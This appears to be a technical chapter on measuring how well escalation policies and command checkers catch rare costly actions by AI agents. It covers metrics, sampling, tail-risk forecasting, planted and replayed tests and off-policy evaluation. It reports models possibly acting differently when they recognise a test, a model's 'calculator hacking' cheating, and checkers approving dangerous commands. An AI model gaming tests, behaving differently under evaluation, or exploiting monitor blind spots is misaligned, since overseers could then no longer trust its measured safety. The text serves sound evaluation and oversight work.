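A metric can hide a problem even when the builder knows every outcome. Suppose a company replaces the risk-based policy from the running example with one that uses a different model and escalates half as many cases.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Costly cases escalated | 80 | 60 |
| Costly cases missed | 20 | 40 |
| Harmless cases escalated | 9,920 | 4,940 |
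| Harmless cases not escalated | 89,980 | 94,960 |

Suppose also that the old model's 20 misses are spread randomly among the cases it did not escalate, while the new model ranks its 40 misses between 10,001st and 20,000th by risk.

| Metric | Old policy | New policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.1% | 95.0% | Better |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.85 | 0.93 | Better |
| F1 | 0.016 | 0.024 | Better |
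| Recall with 10,000 reviews | 80% | 60% | Worse |
| Expected cost | $300,000 | $450,000 | Worse |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 0.1% of cases | $2,008 | $4,006 | Worse |

Accuracy and F1 improve because the new policy raises 4,980 fewer false alarms and misses 20 more costly cases. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random costly case gets a higher score than a random harmless one. This area increases because the new model ranks the costly cases it misses above at least 80% of the harmless ones, but reviewers who can handle 10,000 cases will never see those costly cases.

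Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, explain both failures by how each metric weights misses against false alarms. Accuracy weights them equally. The area under the ROC curve averages over many relative weights, but the model's own scores determine how much each one counts, so the weight given to a miss depends on the model being evaluated. The researchers used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of the three, more than half of the papers that evaluated binary classifiers reported accuracy.

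The other three metrics also have weaknesses. Recall at a fixed review budget is the share of costly cases caught, so it can't improve while misses at that budget rise. But it counts a $1,000 loss the same as a $901,000 one, so it can improve while total damage grows.

Expected cost can fall while misses rise. Cutting 5,000 reviews saves $50,000, which pays for up to five extra misses at $10,000 each. That trade is reasonable if the $10,000 estimate is right, but bad if a miss costs $100,000. Conditional value at risk can also improve while misses rise, for example if a policy catches one $100,000 loss but adds fifty misses of $1,000 each.

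### Curves that leave the cost ratio open

A company that can't agree on the cost of a miss can compare policies over a range of costs. A cost curve plots a policy's expected cost against the cost ratio. If a review costs $10 and a miss costs H dollars, the old policy costs $100,000 + 20H and the new one costs $50,000 + 40H. Comparing these two with the policies that always or never escalate gives the following ranges of H.

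| Cost of one miss | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below $833 | Never escalate |
| $833 to $2,500 | New policy |
| $2,500 to $45,000 | Old policy |
| Above $45,000 | Always escalate |

People who disagree about whether a miss costs $5,000 or $40,000 can still agree to keep the old policy. In practice the builder would also adjust each policy's threshold as the cost changed, so a full cost curve shows the best each model could do at each cost ratio.

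Decision curve analysis, which comes from medicine, makes a similar comparison in terms of benefit. For a threshold t and n cases,

net benefit = [costly cases escalated − false alarms × t/(1 − t)] / n.

At the running example's threshold of 0.1%, 999 false alarms cancel out one caught harm. The old policy has a net benefit of about 70 harms stopped per 100,000 cases, after deducting 10 for false alarms. The new policy has a net benefit of about 55, and escalating every case or none gives zero.

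The emergency triage study by Raita and colleagues shows why a whole curve can be more informative than one cutoff. At the cutoffs they used for their main results, the random forest caught 298 more critically ill patients than the nurses' triage levels did but raised 7,540 more false alarms, so it did better only if missing a critically ill patient was more than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. When they let the model's threshold vary with the relative harm of the two errors, its net benefit was higher than that of the nurses' levels over the whole range they plotted.

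Some single-number summaries also average over cost ratios. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Flores and colleagues explain that it equals the average cost of errors when every threshold from 0% to 100% gets equal weight. Only 1% of that weight falls on thresholds below 1%, so the score barely reflects the performance of a policy with a threshold of 0.1%. In the running example, a model that gives every case a risk of zero has a Brier score of 0.001, close to the perfect score of 0. The version proposed by Flores and colleagues averages only over thresholds the user considers plausible, which might be 0.05% to 0.5% in this example.

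### Risk–coverage curves and their flaws

Researchers often use risk–coverage curves to evaluate models that can decline to answer. Coverage is the share of cases on which the model acts, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. To draw the curve, researchers rank the cases from most to least confident and plot selective risk as coverage grows. The area under the curve (AURC) is a common summary, and a lower value is better.

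Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to errors the model made with high confidence. This happens because an error at position i in the confidence ranking adds 1/k to the selective risk at every position k from i onwards. With 100,000 cases, an error in first place has a total weight of about 12.1, roughly 17 times the weight of an error in the middle (about 0.69).

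Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of errors at each point by the number of all cases, not just those on which the model acts. An error ranked first then has only twice the weight of one ranked in the middle. Using AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of 13 ways of scoring confidence on five of six datasets.

Traub and colleagues have the better argument, because AURC's heavy weight on confident errors comes from the division in its formula, not from anyone's judgement of the harm. Weighting those errors heavily may still be reasonable for an escalation policy, since a costly case that looks perfectly safe is the hardest kind to catch, and no practical threshold will pick it out.

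The more important problem here is that both measures average over every level of coverage. A company that can review at most 10% of cases will only operate at coverage between 90% and 100%, so nine tenths of the curve is irrelevant to it. Counting errors equally is a separate problem. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) partly addresses it by allowing loss functions other than the error rate.

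### Sampling where the misses are likely to be

Auditing riskier cases more often, and weighting the results to compensate, can also reduce the number of labels needed to estimate a miss rate. Suppose a builder wants to know how many costly cases the old policy misses among the 90,000 on which it acts. The true number is 20, with 14 among the 10,000 cases just below the threshold and 6 among the 80,000 that look safest.

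The builder labels 5,000 cases from the first group and 4,000 from the second. Each costly case found in the first group counts as 2, and each one found in the second counts as 20. If the labelers find 7 costly cases in the first group, the estimate for that group is 14.

| Found in the safest group | Estimated misses | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 15% |
| 1 | 34 | 30% |

The true miss rate is 20%, and neither result is very close. The estimate is right on average, but it is usually too low when the labelers find nothing in the safest group, which happens about 74% of the time.

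The standard error is about 11 misses. Labeling 9,000 cases completely at random would give about 13, so stratifying helps only a little in this example. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the six misses that the risk model rated safe. Importance sampling, the general form of this method, works well only when the builder already has a fair idea of where the errors are.

The sampling can improve as labels come in. Marchant and Rubinstein's method updates the sampling probabilities after each batch of labels, and it was the best or close to the best in six of seven tests.

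Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used a similar approach to measure how often language models fail at easy math problems. Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its size would take around 10 million random samples. They made the problems from templates by changing names and numbers, and found that failures were concentrated in certain values. On one template, 82% of a model's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their method first samples values at random, then repeatedly shifts the sampling toward values similar to those that produced failures. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer samples than random testing.

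The method may sample some region rarely or never, so that a failure there either gets an enormous weight or never appears. Kim and colleagues therefore keep drawing some samples from the original distribution. If a tenth of the samples come from it, no case can get a weight above ten.

They also left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure reliably, so the large savings apply to failures that someone could already find. A coding agent's commands don't come from a template, and it is harder to know which of their features to vary.

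### Rare outputs from the same input

A language model that checks commands may block a command on most attempts and approve it on a few. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of variation with 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

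Researchers estimated the probability of a harmful answer with fewer samples by altering the model's internal activity to make such answers more common. They then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. In principle, a builder could use the same method to measure how often a checker approves a dangerous command, but only with access to the checker's weights.

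*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers and reaches a rare event in steps. Suppose it keeps the worst tenth of an initial sample, generates more prompts at least that bad, and repeats both steps. If 30% of the final sample reaches the level of interest, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

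They used it to find prompts that make models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. But the method builds its prompts from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often the behavior would occur in real use. Such a figure could help compare two versions of an escalation policy, but it could not replace p in the cost rule.

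### Planted cases

Planting known dangerous cases is the easiest way to get a large test set, because the builder needs 300 of them instead of 300,000 ordinary cases. Planted cases can also be used to test the human reviewers, as in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers.

Planted cases are biased mainly because they contain only the dangers somebody thought of, often in their obvious versions. Anthropic's classifier missed a much smaller share of generated data leaks than of real overeager actions. These are different kinds of harm, so the gap does not measure the bias directly, but a company that had tested only the generated leaks would have greatly overestimated how well the classifier worked.

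The measured miss rate also depends on the mix of planted cases. Suppose a policy misses 2% of leaks and 30% of deletions. A test with equal numbers of each gives a miss rate of 16%. If real costly cases are one tenth leaks and nine tenths deletions, the true rate is about 27%. The builder can reweight the results to match the real mix, but the usual evidence for that mix is a list of past incidents, which leaves out harms that nobody noticed.

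Planting too many cases changes the reviewers' behavior. People catch more targets when targets are common, so a reviewer who sees a planted danger in one prompt out of 20 will probably do better than one who sees a real danger in one out of 1,000. A realistic test of reviewers therefore still requires many prompts, although nobody has to label them. Language models may also behave differently if they recognize a planted case as a test.

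### Replaying past cases

Replaying real cases with the new system gives a more realistic test set. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They kept each conversation up to a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to grade that reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. They then compared the predicted rates with those measured after release.

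When the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Tests built from deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. The new model also suspected it was being tested about as rarely in the simulation as in real use.

The predicted rates were less reliable. The worst error for GPT-5.4 involved a form of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Across all 20 kinds, the predictions were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

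Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as differences in how tools behaved. Using conversations from an older model mattered less. This is a concern for testing coding agents by simulation, because most of the harm they can do comes through tools.

A builder could replay logged commands through a new escalation policy to see which ones it would let through. This would show the policy's choices, but not the harm that commands stopped by people would have caused. Even 100,000 replayed cases would contain only about 100 costly ones.

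### Extrapolating beyond the test

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates events more extreme than any on record, such as a once-in-a-century flood. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied it to language models. They first estimate, for each test query, the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behavior. They turn this into a score, −ln(−ln p), and use the fact that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

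ln(share of queries with a higher score) ≈ a × score + b.

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 queries, these cover roughly the top 1% to the top 0.1%. Extending the line to the top 0.001% gives a forecast for the worst query among 100,000.

In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

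A builder could use the same method to forecast how likely a checker is to approve the worst of 100,000 dangerous commands. But a tenfold error can reverse a cost rule's decision, as it would if the threshold were 0.1% and the estimate were 0.3% instead of 0.03%. The forecasts also depend on only ten scores and assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. A forecast based on deletions can't predict a kind of leak that the test never included.

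Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a stand-in for p, because repeated sampling was expensive. Angell and colleagues replaced this with their own estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They then calculated the chance that at least one of n new queries has a probability above some level τ, which is

1 − (share of queries with a probability of at most τ)^n.

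If one dangerous command in 10,000 has more than a 50% chance of getting past a checker, a random sample of 10,000 dangerous commands has a 63% chance of including at least one such command. The forecasts matched the results on unseen queries well, but the researchers had split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so most of the "unseen" queries probably had close relatives in the test set. Forecasting results for new kinds of request would be a harder test.

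### Judging a new policy from an old log

Off-policy evaluation doesn't need new cases at all. It estimates a new policy's cost from the logged cases in which the person happened to choose what the new policy would choose. The standard method, inverse propensity scoring, applies inverse probability weighting to these cases:

estimated cost per case = (1/n) × Σ match_i × cost_i / μ_i.

Here match_i is 1 if the new policy makes the same choice as the person on case i and 0 if not, cost_i is the recorded cost, and μ_i is the probability that a person would make that choice in such a case.

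Suppose the log contains 10 commands that would each destroy $10,000 worth of backups. People approve such commands only 1% of the time, but the new policy would act on all 10, at a true cost of $100,000. The estimate of that cost depends entirely on whether anyone happened to approve one of them.

| Approvals in the log | Probability | Cost added to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4% | $0 |
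| 1 | 9.1% | $1,000,000 |
| 2 or more | 0.4% | $2,000,000 or more |

The estimate averages exactly $100,000 over many logs, but no single log produces that figure. In nine logs out of ten, the new policy appears to have done no harm to the backups. In most of the others, one case with a weight of 100 adds more than three times the old policy's total cost to the estimate.

Capping the weights makes the estimate more stable but biases it. With a cap of 10, one approval adds $100,000, and the average over many logs falls to $10,000, a tenth of the true cost, which makes the new policy look safer than it is.

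The builder also has to estimate the probability of each human choice from the log, because people don't record these probabilities as a computer choosing at random can. If the true approval rate is 0.1% and the builder estimates 1%, the estimated cost will again average a tenth of what it should be.

A doubly robust estimator adds a model that predicts the cost of each choice. It starts with the predicted cost of what the new policy would do, then uses the matching cases to correct the prediction:

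estimated cost per case = (1/n) × Σ [predicted cost_i + match_i × (cost_i − predicted cost_i) / μ_i].

If the model predicts a cost of $9,000 for each of the 10 commands, the estimate is $90,000 when nobody approved any of them and $190,000 when somebody approved one. Both are much closer to $100,000 than before, because the weight of 100 now applies only to the model's $1,000 error.

The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the cost model or the probabilities are correct. It does not help much if both are wrong. A cost model trained on a log without any approved backup deletions may well predict a cost near zero for them, and the estimate is then no better than the plain version. The method also does not correct for information that the reviewers had but the log lacks, or supply outcomes for commands that people always stopped.

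Off-policy evaluation is much more reliable for a policy that only adds escalations. People approved 97% of the cases in the running example, so the weights on most approved cases are close to 1, and an extra escalation costs roughly as much as a review, which is a known amount. The builder can use the recorded harms to estimate the savings, but the estimate will leave out harms that nobody noticed.

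### What a test report should contain

A useful report gives a separate miss rate for each type of harm, with an uncertainty interval and the source of the cases. The figures here are invented.

| Type of harm | Source of cases | Costly cases | Misses | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | Past incidents | 40 | 6 | 15% | 7% to 29% |
| Leaked credentials | Planted | 300 | 3 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
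| Unauthorized payments | Simulated | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |

Pooling these results would give a miss rate of 2.3%, which mostly reflects how easy it was to plant leaks and hides the 15% rate for deletions. Finding no misses in 50 payment cases is also much weaker evidence than it looks, since a true miss rate of 5% would produce that result about 8% of the time.

Miss rates mean little without the review budget, because any policy can reach zero misses by escalating everything. The report should therefore state what share of ordinary cases the policy escalated at the same threshold, and whether reviewers could handle that many cases. If the miss rates assume perfect reviewers, the report should also give the share of escalated harms that reviewers stopped.

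*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists other sources of uncertainty in language-model services, including mistakes in judging outcomes, dependence between cases and changes over time. A report can address these by including who labeled the cases, how many distinct incidents or templates they came from, and which versions of the agent and the checker the test used.

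Finally, the report should state the assumed cost of a review and of each type of harm, along with the costs at which a different policy would become cheaper. For the two policies compared earlier, that threshold is $2,500 per miss. A manager who doesn't know whether a miss costs $10,000 or $30,000 may still be confident that it costs more than $2,500.
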